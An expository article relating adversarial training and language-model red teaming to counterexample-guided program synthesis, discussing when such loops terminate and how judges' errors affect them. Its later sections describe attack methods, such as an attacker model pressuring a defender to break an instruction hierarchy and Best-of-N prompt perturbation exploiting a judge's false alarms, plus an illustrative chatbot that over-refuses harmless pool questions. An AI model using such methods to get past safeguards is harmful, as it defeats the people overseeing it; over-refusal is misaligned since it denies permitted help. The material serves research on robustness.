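# Adversarial training as counterexample-guided synthesis, and when the loop terminates

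## Two loops: program synthesis from counterexamples and adversarial training

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models more reliable. Developers search for inputs on which a model gives a wrong or unacceptable output, train the model to do better on them, and then search again. The method began with image classifiers in 2013 and 2014. Developers of language models later adopted a similar routine called red teaming, in which they use people or other models to provoke bad answers, then retrain the model on those cases.

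Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) comes from program synthesis, the branch of computer science that tries to get computers to write programs from a description of what the programs should do. Like adversarial training, it alternates between finding an input that breaks the current candidate and producing a new candidate. The clearest difference is that CEGIS proves a program correct before returning it, whereas adversarial training usually stops because successful attacks have become rare or the budget has run out, without any proof about untested inputs.

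### Programs with holes

*Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) introduced SKETCH, a language in which programmers leave out the parts that are hard to get right. One of its examples is a routine that marks the position of the rightmost 0 in a string of bits, so that 1010 0111 becomes 0000 1000. A slow version, which checks the bits from the right and stops at the first 0, is easy to write. A fast version uses a trick with addition, and a programmer may remember its general form but not the numbers in it. In SKETCH the programmer writes `~(x + ??) & (x + ??)`, with ?? in place of each forgotten number. The slow version serves as the specification, which defines the acceptable outputs for each input. The synthesiser then finds the two numbers, 0 and 1.

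Put generally, the synthesiser needs constants c such that the completed sketch S agrees with the specification P on every input x:

∃c ∀x: P(x) = S(x, c)

Trying every c on every x is infeasible. *Program sketching*, a later overview (Solar-Lezama, 2012), mentions sketches with as many as 2¹²⁸ possible inputs and others with more than 2³⁰⁰ possible completions.

The 2006 system gets around this by splitting the work between two SAT solvers, which are programs that either find values that make a logical formula true or prove that none exist. The first solver finds constants that work for every input on a short list, which starts with a single random input. The second solver searches all inputs for a counterexample, an input on which the program completed with those constants violates the specification. If it finds one, the counterexample is added to the list and the first solver runs again.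 If it proves that none exists, the program is correct and the loop ends. The loop also ends if no constants work for every input on the list, because then no completion of the sketch can be correct and the programmer has to write a different sketch.

Two years later, *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures*, by Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík, extended the method to programs that carry out several tasks at once and called it CEGIS, short for counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. "Inductive" here means generalising from examples. Solar-Lezama acknowledges a debt to counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, an earlier technique for checking systems too large to examine state by state. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (Jha and Seshia, 2014) compares CEGIS with two older models of learning, E. Mark Gold's theory of learning a language from a stream of examples and Dana Angluin's model, in which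 a learner asks a teacher questions.

*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) calls the part that proposes candidates the learner and the part that answers its questions the oracle. In CEGIS, the question is always whether the candidate fails on any input. An oracle that finds a counterexample whenever one exists is a verifier, so its failure to find one amounts to a proof that the candidate is correct.

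### A run by hand

Suppose the task is to find a whole number c from 0 to 15 such that c is at least x(10 − x)/2 for every whole number x from 0 to 10. The inequality is the specification, the eleven values of x are the inputs, and the sixteen values of c are the candidates. The learner always proposes the smallest c that satisfies the inequality for every x on its list.

At first the list is empty, so the learner proposes 0. The verifier finds that this fails at x = 1, where the right-hand side is 1 × 9 / 2 = 4.5. Now x = 1 goes on the list, and the smallest whole number that passes there is 5. The whole run looks like this:

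| Round | Counterexamples on the list | Candidate c | Verifier's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | fails at x = 1, which needs at least 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | fails at x = 3, which needs at least 10.5 |
| 3 | 1, 3 | 11 | fails at x = 5, which needs at least 12.5 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 5 | 13 | no failure at any of the eleven inputs |

In the last round the verifier has to go through every x. The right-hand side climbs through 0, 4.5, 8, 10.5 and 12 to 12.5 and then comes back down through the same values, so 13 passes everywhere and the loop stops. (14 and 15 would also have been correct, but the learner's rule never gets that far.)

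Eight of the eleven inputs never appeared on the list. The counterexample x = 5 alone would have been enough, and a verifier that always returned the worst violation would have produced it in the first round. A verifier that always returned the smallest failing x would have returned 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn, so the learner would have needed five corrections to reach the same answer.

### Why a few examples usually suffice

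Solar-Lezama's explanation, which he calls the bounded observation hypothesis, is that for most sketches a small set of inputs is enough to determine a correct completion. His example is a routine that removes an element from a linked list. The list can be of any length, but a plausible routine goes wrong in only a few situations, such as removing the first, last or only element. A routine that handles these and the ordinary case will probably handle everything. The verifier finds the awkward cases, so no one has to think of them.

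The largest test in the 2006 work was AES, a standard cipher. The sketch left 32,768 bits of lookup tables blank, and a single input block has 128 bits. Solar-Lezama and colleagues report that the loop still finished after 655 rounds, with about 13 minutes of synthesis and 66 minutes of verification. In the 2012 tests, the number of rounds grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of distinct candidates, though with considerable scatter. This is about what one would expect if each counterexample rules out a fraction of the remaining candidates.

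The hypothesis is empirical and can fail. Solar-Lezama gives the example of a sketch that adds two 4-bit numbers by looking up their sum in a table whose entries are all blank. Each input fixes one entry and gives no information about the others, so the loop has to work through every input. It still stops, because there are finitely many inputs.

### Training on adversarial examples

The other loop started from a surprising finding about neural networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest pixel changes that would make it output a different label of their choosing. The changes they found were too small to see. They named the altered images adversarial examples, and one figure shows a column of assorted pictures, all slightly altered, that the network labels as ostriches.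 Random noise had far less effect. When noise was so heavy that people could hardly read handwritten digits, a classifier still got about half of them right, whereas adversarial changes less than a tenth as large brought its accuracy to zero.

Szegedy and colleagues also mixed a pool of the adversarial examples they had found into the training data of a small digit-recognition network, and kept replacing part of the pool with new ones. The network's error on ordinary test digits fell below 1.2 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for a network of the same size trained without the pool. This procedure is already the loop in outline, although they measured ordinary accuracy rather than resistance to further attack.

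Their search was too slow for regular use. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a much cheaper one that relies on the gradient. A network's loss is a number that measures how wrong its output is. Ordinary training computes how the loss would change if each of the network's weights moved slightly, and then moves the weights so that the loss falls. An attack leaves the weights alone, computes how the loss would change if each pixel moved slightly, and moves the pixels so that the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step, shifting every pixel by the same small amount ε:

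x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights and J the loss. Later attacks take many smaller steps and, after each one, bring the image back within the maximum allowed distance from the original if it has moved too far.

The attack took little compute, so Goodfellow and colleagues could run it throughout training, always against the current version of the network. They gave the attacked images the same weight as the clean ones. This training cut the error rate on adversarially altered digits from 89.4 per cent to 17.9 per cent. A network trained on digits with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2 per cent of the adversarial ones, so the gain came from looking for failures, and varying the inputs at random achieved almost nothing. The adversarially trained network was still confident when it made mistakes, with an average confidence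 of 81.4 per cent on the digits it got wrong.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then wrote down exactly what such training is supposed to achieve. They begin by fixing a perturbation set, the set of altered versions of an input that the attacker may use. In their experiments it contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by no more than a fixed amount. The aim is then to find weights θ that solve

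min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S contains the allowed changes δ, L is the loss and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, to find the most damaging allowed change. The outer minimum is the problem of training. If the value of the whole expression is close to zero, no allowed change fools the network, and that would be a guarantee of much the same kind as a finished run of CEGIS.

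This scheme only approximates the inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues did so with repeated gradient steps. To see how good the approximation was, they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that gradient attacks would not do much better, but granted that isolated, more damaging changes might exist. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks reached an accuracy of 89 per cent on handwritten digits and 46 per cent on a standard set of small colour photographs.

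In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) distinguish verifiers from falsifiers, which return real counterexamples but may miss some, and they class adversarial attacks as falsifiers. A falsifier's failure to find a counterexample doesn't show that none exists. In the task of finding c, an oracle that tried only the inputs 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 would accept c = 8, which fails at every x from 3 to 7.

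### From pixels to prompts

Small steps are harder to make in text because even a slight edit to a sentence can change its meaning a great deal, as Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) point out in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*. To attack a classifier that flags offensive messages, they had crowdworkers write messages that the workers themselves considered offensive but that the classifier passed as safe. After every thousand such messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on all the rounds so far and had the workers attack the new version.

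The first retrained classifier scored 71.8 out of 100 on unseen attacks from the first round. It scored zero on the second round's attacks because the workers had kept only messages that it missed. The classifier produced by the third round scored about 60 on that round's attacks. The workers found each version harder to beat than the last.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a language model as the attacker. It generated half a million questions for a chatbot, and a classifier judged that 18,444 of them had drawn offensive replies. Reinforcement learning raised the attacker's success rate from 3.7 per cent to over 40 per cent, but 78 per cent of the questions it then produced contained the word "invisible". Perez and colleagues warn against treating the method as an exhaustive search, so it too is a falsifier. Ganguli, Lovitt and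 colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, used human attackers. They released 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and found that models trained with human feedback were harder to attack at larger sizes, while the other types they tested were not.

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, automated both halves of the loop. They alternated between training an attacking model on the prompts that had worked and training a target model on those of its own replies that scored well for both safety and helpfulness. After four rounds, the target's rate of unsafe replies to adversarial test prompts had fallen by up to 84.7 per cent. Ge and colleagues remark that each update may open up new weaknesses, and they describe the process as continuing until the target can withstand the attacking model. This stopping rule tests the target against only one attacker, and a different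 attacker might do better.

Adversarial training differs from formal synthesis in more than its use of attacks instead of a verifier. Formal synthesis, as Jha and Seshia observe, requires a program that meets its specification exactly, whereas machine learning ordinarily tolerates some errors. Boetius and colleagues also caution that the termination results for program synthesis apply only to finite sets of inputs, so they do not carry over to the continuous inputs that neural networks take. This leaves open the conditions under which adversarial training can stop with a proof, as the synthesis loop does.

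## Adversarial training stated as a synthesis problem, and the ways it can end

### The repair problem

Adversarial training has to be stated as a problem with a definite solution before we can ask when it can stop with a proof. Boetius and colleagues do this for neural network repair, which means changing a trained network so that it meets a specification it currently violates. The repaired network must give acceptable outputs on every input the specification covers and, subject to that constraint, should do its ordinary job as well as possible.

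They write a specification as a set X of allowed inputs together with a set of acceptable outputs. A satisfaction function f then gives each output a score: f(y) is zero or more if the output y is acceptable, and negative if it isn't. For a network that must never choose a speed above 30, f(y) = 30 − y would do, and an output of 50 would score −20. A second function, J(θ), measures how badly the network with weights θ does its ordinary job. J can be the usual training loss, or it can be the distance between the new weights and the old ones if developers want to disturb the network as little as possible. The repair problem is then

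minimise J(θ) subject to f(net_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in X

where net_θ(x) is the network's output on x.

Every x in X adds a constraint. If X contains all the images within a small distance of a photograph, and pixels can take any value in a range, there are infinitely many constraints and no optimiser can go through them one by one. Problems of this form belong to robust optimisation, and a common way to approximate them is to keep a finite selection of the constraints and ignore the rest. Counterexample-guided repair does this over and over, and it takes the selection from the failures of the networks it has already tried:

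1. Start with an empty list of counterexamples.
2. Find weights θ that make J as small as possible while f(net_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x on the list.
3. Search the whole of X for the input on which f(net_θ(x)) is lowest.
4. If that lowest value is zero or more, stop and return θ. Otherwise add the input to the list and go back to step 2.

On the first pass the list is empty, so the optimisation in step 2 is ordinary training. On every later pass it has a finite number of constraints, one for each failure found so far. The search in step 3 serves as the verifier. It looks for the worst violation in X, the point where f is lowest, so if f is not negative there, no violation exists. This holds only if the search finds the true minimum, which solvers for mixed-integer programming (optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers) can do for some common types of network. For step 2, Boetius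 and colleagues require only a local minimum, meaning weights that no small change would improve.

The earlier task of finding a whole number c that is at least x(10 − x)/2 for every x from 0 to 10 fits this scheme. Here J(c) = c, and f is c − x(10 − x)/2, the amount by which c exceeds what x requires. The learner minimised J under the constraints found so far by proposing the smallest c that passed on its list.

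Proposition 4.1 of Boetius and colleagues states that whenever this algorithm stops, its result solves the original problem with all of its constraints. The algorithm stops only when the search has found no violation in X, so the final θ meets every constraint. It also has the lowest J of any network that meets the constraints on the list. Every network that meets all the constraints also meets those on the list, so none has a lower J than θ. This is why the loop returned 13, the smallest correct answer, rather than 14 or 15 in the task of finding c. If the optimiser finds only local minima, the same argument shows that the result is a local minimum of the full problem.

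If a falsifier replaces the verifier, the final θ may violate constraints that never reached the list, so the argument no longer shows that θ is correct. But if the optimiser finds true minima, J(θ) is still no higher than it would be for the best correct network. An unfinished run therefore gives a lower bound on J for every correct network. For example, once the listed constraints force c up to 11, every correct c must be at least 11. A model from an unfinished run can also perform better on its ordinary task than any correct model could, so good performance on that task is not evidence that the repair is complete.

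The proposition doesn't establish whether the algorithm stops. Boetius and colleagues prove that it stops for some simple models and give examples where it doesn't, but they have no answer for ordinary neural networks with bounded inputs.

The same loop works for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to choose actions. In *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024), a counterexample is a starting state from which the model behaves unsafely. The exit test differs slightly in that the loop continues as long as any state on the accumulated list, old or new, is still a counterexample. This extra check is needed because training often can't guarantee that a repair fixes every listed failure.

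### Two questions for the oracle

Jha and Seshia place CEGIS within a wider family of methods, which they call oracle-guided inductive synthesis. In each method a learner asks an oracle questions, and the methods differ in which questions they allow. The learner might ask for an example of correct behaviour, or whether a given example is correct. It might also ask whether some other program fits all the examples so far and, if so, for an input on which the two programs differ. This last question is useful when a full check of a program takes a lot of computation, because that check can wait until only one program still fits.

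Two of their queries test whether the current candidate is wrong. In a counterexample query, the oracle returns a counterexample if it can find one and otherwise returns a blank. In a correctness query, the oracle answers yes, or answers no and supplies a counterexample. The two queries therefore differ only when the oracle returns no counterexample: a yes establishes that the candidate meets the specification, but a blank does not.

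Jha and Seshia define CEGIS with the weaker counterexample query because people have applied it to problems where no algorithm can always decide whether a candidate is correct. When the oracle can prove correctness, as in SKETCH, the stronger query replaces the weaker one. Under this definition, adversarial training can still be a form of CEGIS without a proof.

The attackers that Dinan, Perez, Ganguli, Ge and their colleagues used on language models all answered only the counterexample query. So does the attacker in *IH-Challenge* (2026), which trains models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of whose instructions take priority when they conflict. The attacker is a language model without safety guardrails. It writes a low-priority message meant to make the defending model break the ranking, tries it on the current defender, receives feedback from a grader, and revises, up to a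 fixed number of attempts. The defender then trains on the attacker's last message, whether the attacker stopped early or reached the limit. The procedure doesn't guarantee that this message works or that there was no better one.

In *IH-Challenge*, the attacker's weights stay fixed, but its attacks get harder during training because it gets feedback from a defender that is improving. The defender also does better against attacks held out of training. Both results suggest that the loop is useful, but the attacker's failure to find a successful attack still doesn't prove that none exists.

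An experiment by Boetius and colleagues shows that a gradient attack can miss counterexamples. To repair a network that classifies handwritten digits, they searched for counterexamples with the attack and ran a verifier only when the attack found nothing more. The verifier often found further counterexamples instead of confirming that the network was correct, and the network needed several more repairs. The attack was still useful because it was about ten times as fast as the verifier and sometimes found worse violations.

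### Matching the parts

The table sets the parts of the synthesis loop beside their nearest equivalents in the two kinds of training.

| Synthesis loop | Adversarial training of an image classifier | Red teaming and retraining of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | gradient training on attacked images | further training on the failures found |
| Oracle | a gradient attack within the perturbation set | people or another model writing prompts |
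| Specification | every altered image keeps the original's label | the verdict of a person, a classifier or a grading program |
| List of counterexamples | often only the attacks made for the current training step | a stored collection of prompts, or only the latest ones |
| Performance measure J | loss on unaltered images | quality of replies to ordinary requests |

Some of these matches are inexact. In image training, the data determine both J and the set of allowed inputs, X. The attacker may alter the photographs in the training set, so X consists of the neighbourhoods of those photographs. A proof for that X would not cover altered versions of photographs outside the training set, whereas a sketch's specification covers every input that the program can receive.

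The judge is another weak point, because a classifier that judges chatbot replies can be mistaken. Each time it labels an acceptable reply as unacceptable, the list gains a false counterexample. A falsifier's counterexamples must all be real, so an attacker that relies on such a judge isn't even a falsifier.

The learners also differ. In Jha and Seshia's account of CEGIS, the learner is consistent, meaning that every new candidate must agree with all the examples and counterexamples received so far. The repair algorithm's learner is consistent too, because each listed failure is a constraint. Boetius and colleagues contrast their formulation with the kind of training that Mądry and colleagues introduced, which minimises the average of the worst-case losses on each image. This training may leave a failure in place if removing it would increase the loss more elsewhere.

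In the search for c, for example, suppose the list contains x = 1, 3 and 5, which require c to be at least 4.5, 10.5 and 12.5. A learner that treats these as constraints proposes 13. If the learner instead minimises c plus 2.5 times the average shortfall on the list, it proposes 11, even though x = 5 is already on the list. At c = 11 the only shortfall is 1.5, at x = 5, so the average is 0.5 and the total is 12.25. This is lower than the total for any other whole number, including 13, which has no shortfall and a total of 13.

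A weight above 6 would have made the learner propose 13 at once. But nobody knows the right weight in advance, and for a neural network a heavier penalty on attacked inputs may reduce ordinary performance more than the developers will accept. Repetition can also help. If the oracle kept returning x = 5 and the learner counted every copy, its proposal would rise to 12, and then to 13 once x = 5 made up more than four-fifths of the list. The balance between failures thus depends on how often the attacker finds each one, a frequency that does not affect a consistent learner.

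### How a run can go

A run ends with a proof when a verifier establishes that the current candidate has no counterexample in X. The four-round search that stopped at c = 13 ended this way because the verifier had tried all eleven inputs. *Fossil 2.0* (2023) describes a tool that can reach such proofs over continuous ranges of inputs. It trains neural networks to serve as certificates, which are functions whose properties prove something about how a physical system behaves. The tool trains a candidate on a finite set of sample points, then a symbolic solver checks it over the whole range and returns counterexamples if it fails. The loop repeats until the solver proves that no counterexamples exist or time runs out.

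When the time or another budget runs out first, the run stops without a proof, and what the developers know depends on whether it stopped at the attack step or the training step. Suppose an attacker picks three of the eleven inputs at random in each round. Given c = 11, it picks 0, 2 and 9, finds no failure, and the developers stop. They don't know whether 11 is correct, though in fact it fails at 4, 5 and 6. If the attacker had instead found the failure at x = 5, but the developers had no money left for another round of training, they would know that 11 is wrong.

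*Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) uses a loop that can end in that second way. A language model tries to find a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings. A teacher responds to each wrong attempt with counterexamples, which go into the model's next prompt. The loop ends when the model finds the target or reaches a fixed number of attempts. If the attempts run out, the last answer is known to be wrong, whereas a chatbot that a red team failed to break in its last week of work may or may not still be flawed.

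A run can also reach a correct model without anyone being able to tell. Jha and Seshia say that a learner converges if, from some round onwards, its candidate is correct and never changes. They do not require the learner to recognise this and stop. Suppose the random attacker continues after its failure against c = 11, and in round nine it picks x = 5 and the learner moves to 13. Every later attack fails, but this doesn't show the developers that the model is correct, because they could see the same for a while with c = 12, which fails only at x = 5. Against c = 12, this attacker would find nothing for ten rounds in a row about 4 per cent of the time.

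In this example, every input has a known chance of being tried, so a long run of failed attacks is evidence that no counterexample remains. An attacker that never tries x = 5 would provide no such evidence, however long it ran, and the learner could settle permanently on a wrong answer. Human red teams and attacking models are harder to assess because no one knows the chance that they will try a given prompt.

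This notion of convergence comes from Gold's theory of language learning, and philosophers use it to study scientific inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) illustrates it with an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time. The ornithologist concludes after the first black raven that all ravens are black, and abandons that conclusion only if a raven of another colour appears. This method eventually settles on the right answer whether or not all ravens are black, but if they are, the ornithologist can never be sure of it.

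In Jha and Seshia's theory, even a perfect check doesn't always show that synthesis is finished. Their oracle compares a candidate, treated as a set of behaviours, with a target set, and reports any behaviour that the candidate allows but the target doesn't. If there is none, the candidate may still exclude behaviours that the target allows. The learner can discover these only from a separate stream of positive examples, which may never end. Similarly, a chatbot that refused every request would pass a perfect check for harmful answers. To know that adversarial training is finished, developers need a specification that covers both kinds of mistake and an oracle that can check for both.

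Other runs produce new counterexamples forever. *Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (Hu, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example, in which the task is to find a constant greater than every whole number x. If the learner proposes 1, the verifier returns x = 1. The learner then proposes 2, the verifier returns x = 2, and so on. The learner can always satisfy a finite list of counterexamples by going one higher than the largest, but no constant is greater than all whole numbers.

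A run can go on forever even when the problem has a solution. Boetius and colleagues build a small network for which many weight settings would meet the specification, but the optimiser keeps returning others that have a lower objective value and violate the specification at inputs further out. An observer also cannot tell that a run is endless by waiting, since the AES synthesis took hundreds of rounds to finish.

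When the loop cycles, each round also finds a failure, but the failures are repeats of earlier ones. Suppose a chatbot should explain how to chlorinate a swimming pool but refuse to explain how to make chlorine gas. The first version answers both questions. Red teamers report the answer about gas, the developers retrain on that case alone, and the second version refuses both questions. Testers report the refusal about pools, the developers retrain on that alone, and the third version answers both questions again. Each correction was right, and a model that handled both questions properly was available, but no round of retraining used both cases.

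A consistent learner can't cycle in this way. Each rejected candidate failed on a counterexample that is now on the list, and the learner proposes only candidates that pass on the whole list, so it never proposes the same one twice. If there are finitely many candidates and the oracle is a verifier, the run must therefore end, either with a proof or with no candidates left. This applies to neural networks too, because computers store weights with limited precision. But a network with a million 16-bit weights has 2¹⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so the guarantee is of no practical use on its own. Developers who suspect cycling can at least keep the old counterexamples and test every new model on them.

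### Discovering that no model will do

The remaining possibility is that no model in the hypothesis class can meet the specification. Suppose c can be at most 10. The verifier returns x = 5, which requires c to be at least 12.5, so this one counterexample rules out every candidate. The run then ends with a proof that the class contains no solution, instead of the verified model the developers wanted.

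As in SKETCH, a list of inputs that no candidate can satisfy shows that the whole problem has no solution. Hu, Breck and colleagues (2019), in *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, use this fact where there are infinitely many candidate programs. In one of their examples, the program must return the larger of two numbers x and y, but it can only add together copies of x, y, 0 and 1. Every such program computes ax + by + k for some non-negative integers a, b and k. To be correct on the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), a program must have k = 0, a = 1 and b = 1. It then returns 2 on the input (1, 1), where the right answer is 1, so these four inputs rule out every program in the class. Their software took half a second to prove this for the final list.

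They tested their tool on 132 problems, most of them made impossible by removing something that a solution needed. It proved 59 of them impossible, using between one and nine inputs each time. Existing synthesis tools had timed out on all of these. Hu and colleagues' 2020 method raised the number to 70. No method can succeed on every impossible problem, because the general question is undecidable. One obstacle is specific to counterexamples. When the problem is to find a constant greater than every whole number, each finite list of counterexamples has a solution, so no such list can show that the full problem has none.

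Another obstacle for adversarial training is that proving impossibility requires showing that no model in the class fits the list of counterexamples. Gradient training searches for weights that fit, but it can miss them. Its failure to remove a set of counterexamples therefore doesn't prove that no such weights exist, just as an attack's failure to find a counterexample doesn't prove that a model is correct.

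Boetius and colleagues measured how often this happens in a simple case. They took 100 linear regression models from a system for looking up database records and tried to repair them so that their errors stayed within a fixed limit. An exact method, which finds a repair for such models whenever one exists, repaired 72, so the other 28 were impossible to repair. Two existing tools that use counterexample-guided loops repaired 58 and 30, so they failed on 14 and 42 repairable models. Without the exact method, nobody could have distinguished those failures from the 28 impossible cases.

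## Who decides what counts as a failure

CEGIS assumes a specification that covers every case. Jha and Seshia define a specification as a set of correct programs, so every candidate is either in it or not, and they assume that the oracle answers each question correctly. SKETCH meets both conditions because the slow version of a routine computes the right output for any input. No such reference exists for deciding whether a blurred picture shows a cat or whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. Developers who train against these failures need a substitute, and if it is wrong, the loop can fail even with a perfect attacker and learner.

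### Three kinds of specification

The nearest thing to SKETCH's reference is a formal property, which a program can check from the inputs and outputs alone. For example, a network might advise pilots on avoiding other aircraft, and a rule might forbid it from reporting that the way is clear when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Once engineers define "close", "straight ahead" and "approaching" numerically, nobody has to judge individual cases. The rule may still leave out a dangerous situation, and a proof that the network satisfies the rule would not reveal the omission.

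The distance bound used in training image classifiers is formal too. A program can check whether the network gives an image within the bound the same label as the original, but developers want the network to label altered images correctly. Nobody has labelled those images, so developers reuse the original photograph's label, which assumes that no change within the bound alters what the picture shows.

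*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested that assumption on a standard set of small colour photographs. Under attack, a leading classifier got 7,371 of 10,000 images right, and the researchers showed the other 2,629 to people. For 727 of these, too few people recognised the labelled object for the image to count as a fair test. Some of the 727 clearly showed something else, and people confidently made the same mistake as the network. Leaving out all 727 raises the classifier's accuracy from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent. In a training loop, each of these images would have required the network to give an answer that people looking at the picture would reject.

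Language models usually need a third kind of specification, a written policy that a person or another model applies to each reply. The policy may not settle the case, however. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged 5,000 replies against OpenAI's published rules for its own models. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 per cent and o3 35.5 per cent. One reply gave a detailed science curriculum for a religious homeschooling family that left out evolution and climate change, as the user had asked. o3 found no false statement in it. The rules leave open whether a deliberate omission breaks a rule about being factual.

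Such disagreements matter most near the line between pass and fail. In *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), three models scored replies from 1 for a flat refusal to 5 for full compliance. They disagreed mainly over whether a refusal was a 1 or a 2, and all three gave at least a 4 to each of the four replies that counted as successful attacks. The study covered only 15 conversations, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

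### The same label or the right label

Carrying a label over is one of two ways to define robustness that Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, contrast. Let h be the model, c the true labelling and B(x) the set of allowed alterations of an input x. Under the "constant-in-the-ball" definition, the model fails at x if

h(z) ≠ c(x) for some z in B(x)

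Under the "exact-in-the-ball" definition, it fails if

h(z) ≠ c(z) for some z in B(x)

In both cases, the model's overall risk is the probability that it fails at a randomly drawn x. The only difference is that the first formula compares the model's answer with the true label of the original input, while the second uses the true label of the altered input.

The definitions disagree near a boundary between classes. Suppose a model must label temperatures of 38.0 °C and above as fever, and an attacker may change a reading by up to 0.2 degrees. The training data contain one reading of 37.9, correctly labelled "no fever", and one of 38.0, correctly labelled "fever".

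| Altered reading | True label | Label carried over from 37.9 | Label carried over from 38.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.7 | no fever | no fever | out of range |
| 37.8 | no fever | no fever | fever |
| 37.9 | no fever | no fever | fever |
| 38.0 | fever | no fever | fever |
| 38.1 | fever | no fever | fever |
| 38.2 | fever | out of range | fever |

A model with its threshold at 38.0 classifies every reading correctly, so it passes the exact test. It fails the constant test at 37.9 because its output changes at 38.0. A model with its threshold at 38.2 passes the constant test at 37.9, although it misclassifies 38.0 and 38.1. With both training readings on the list, no model can pass the constant test, because the two carried-over labels conflict at four of the six readings. The loop would then report that the problem is unrealisable, even though a perfect model exists.

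The exact definition can't produce this conflict, because the true labelling always passes, but it requires someone to know the right answer for every altered input. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest using the constant definition where wide gaps separate the classes, and the exact one where many inputs lie near a boundary. Photographs of cats and lorries mostly fit the first case. Requests to a chatbot often fit the second, since a slight edit can make a harmless question dangerous. That is a reason to judge each new reply afresh, although the outcome then depends on the judge.

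### What a judge's mistakes do to the loop

If a judge passes unacceptable replies, the loop can stop too early. In the task of finding c, for example, a judge that overlooked shortfalls of less than 2 would pass the incorrect candidate 11, and the loop would stop there no matter how thoroughly the attacker searched.

A false alarm adds a constraint that the real specification doesn't contain. If the judge wrongly reported that x = 5 needs at least 14, the learner would return 14, which is correct but higher than necessary. If the judge reported 17 instead, no candidate from 0 to 15 would remain, and the loop would report that the problem has no solution.

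False alarms also make up a larger share of the new counterexamples as training succeeds, so a judge that was good enough for the first round may become useless in later ones. Suppose a judge catches three-quarters of real failures and wrongly flags 1 per cent of acceptable replies. If a tenth of 100,000 replies are real failures, the judge flags 7,500 of them along with 900 acceptable replies, so about 11 per cent of the new counterexamples are false. Once training has cut real failures to one in a thousand, the same judge flags 75 real failures and 999 acceptable replies, so about 93 per cent are false.

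How often real judges err depends heavily on the test. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human verdicts on replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. JADES, which splits the harmful request into sub-questions and scores the reply on each, did best on both test sets, one of which its developers had built. Its verdicts matched the human ones on 92.3 per cent of the 400 replies in that set and 95.2 per cent of the 330 in the other, and it wrongly flagged 5.8 and 3.9 per cent of the unsuccessful attacks as successful.

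The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark, which gives one overall verdict, did worse. It agreed with people on 85.5 per cent of the second set, but only 64.7 per cent of the replies it flagged were real successes. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with people on 77.9 per cent of that set, because most of the attacks had failed.

Missed failures were the larger problem when the safety organisation FAR.AI tested newer models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, labelled 600 jailbreak attempts on four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Their automated check flags a reply only if it scores high enough on all three of compliance, relevance and harmful content. It wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of unsuccessful attempts but missed 23.6 per cent of successful ones (33 per cent in biology). For two of the models, half the sample consisted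 of replies that the check had flagged. It would flag far fewer replies from a well-defended model, so there it would probably raise fewer false alarms and miss an even larger share of successful attempts. A check with few false alarms but many misses is better suited to a public ranking, where a false accusation is harmful, than to deciding when to stop training.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst result, from a test of four older judges against 6,642 human labels. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, their accuracy was often close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A panel did not solve the problem, because on some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. However, the test was unusually hard. People labelled only replies that a different judge had flagged, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge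 gets right. The result therefore doesn't contradict Mu's higher figures. It is still relevant to adversarial training, because there too only flagged replies reach the list.

### Attackers that profit from the scorer's mistakes

An attacker can exploit a judge without any training by trying often enough. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, makes up to 10,000 small random changes to a prompt and keeps whichever reply the judge rates most harmful. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in a thousand, independently each time, 10,000 tries would almost certainly produce a false success. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

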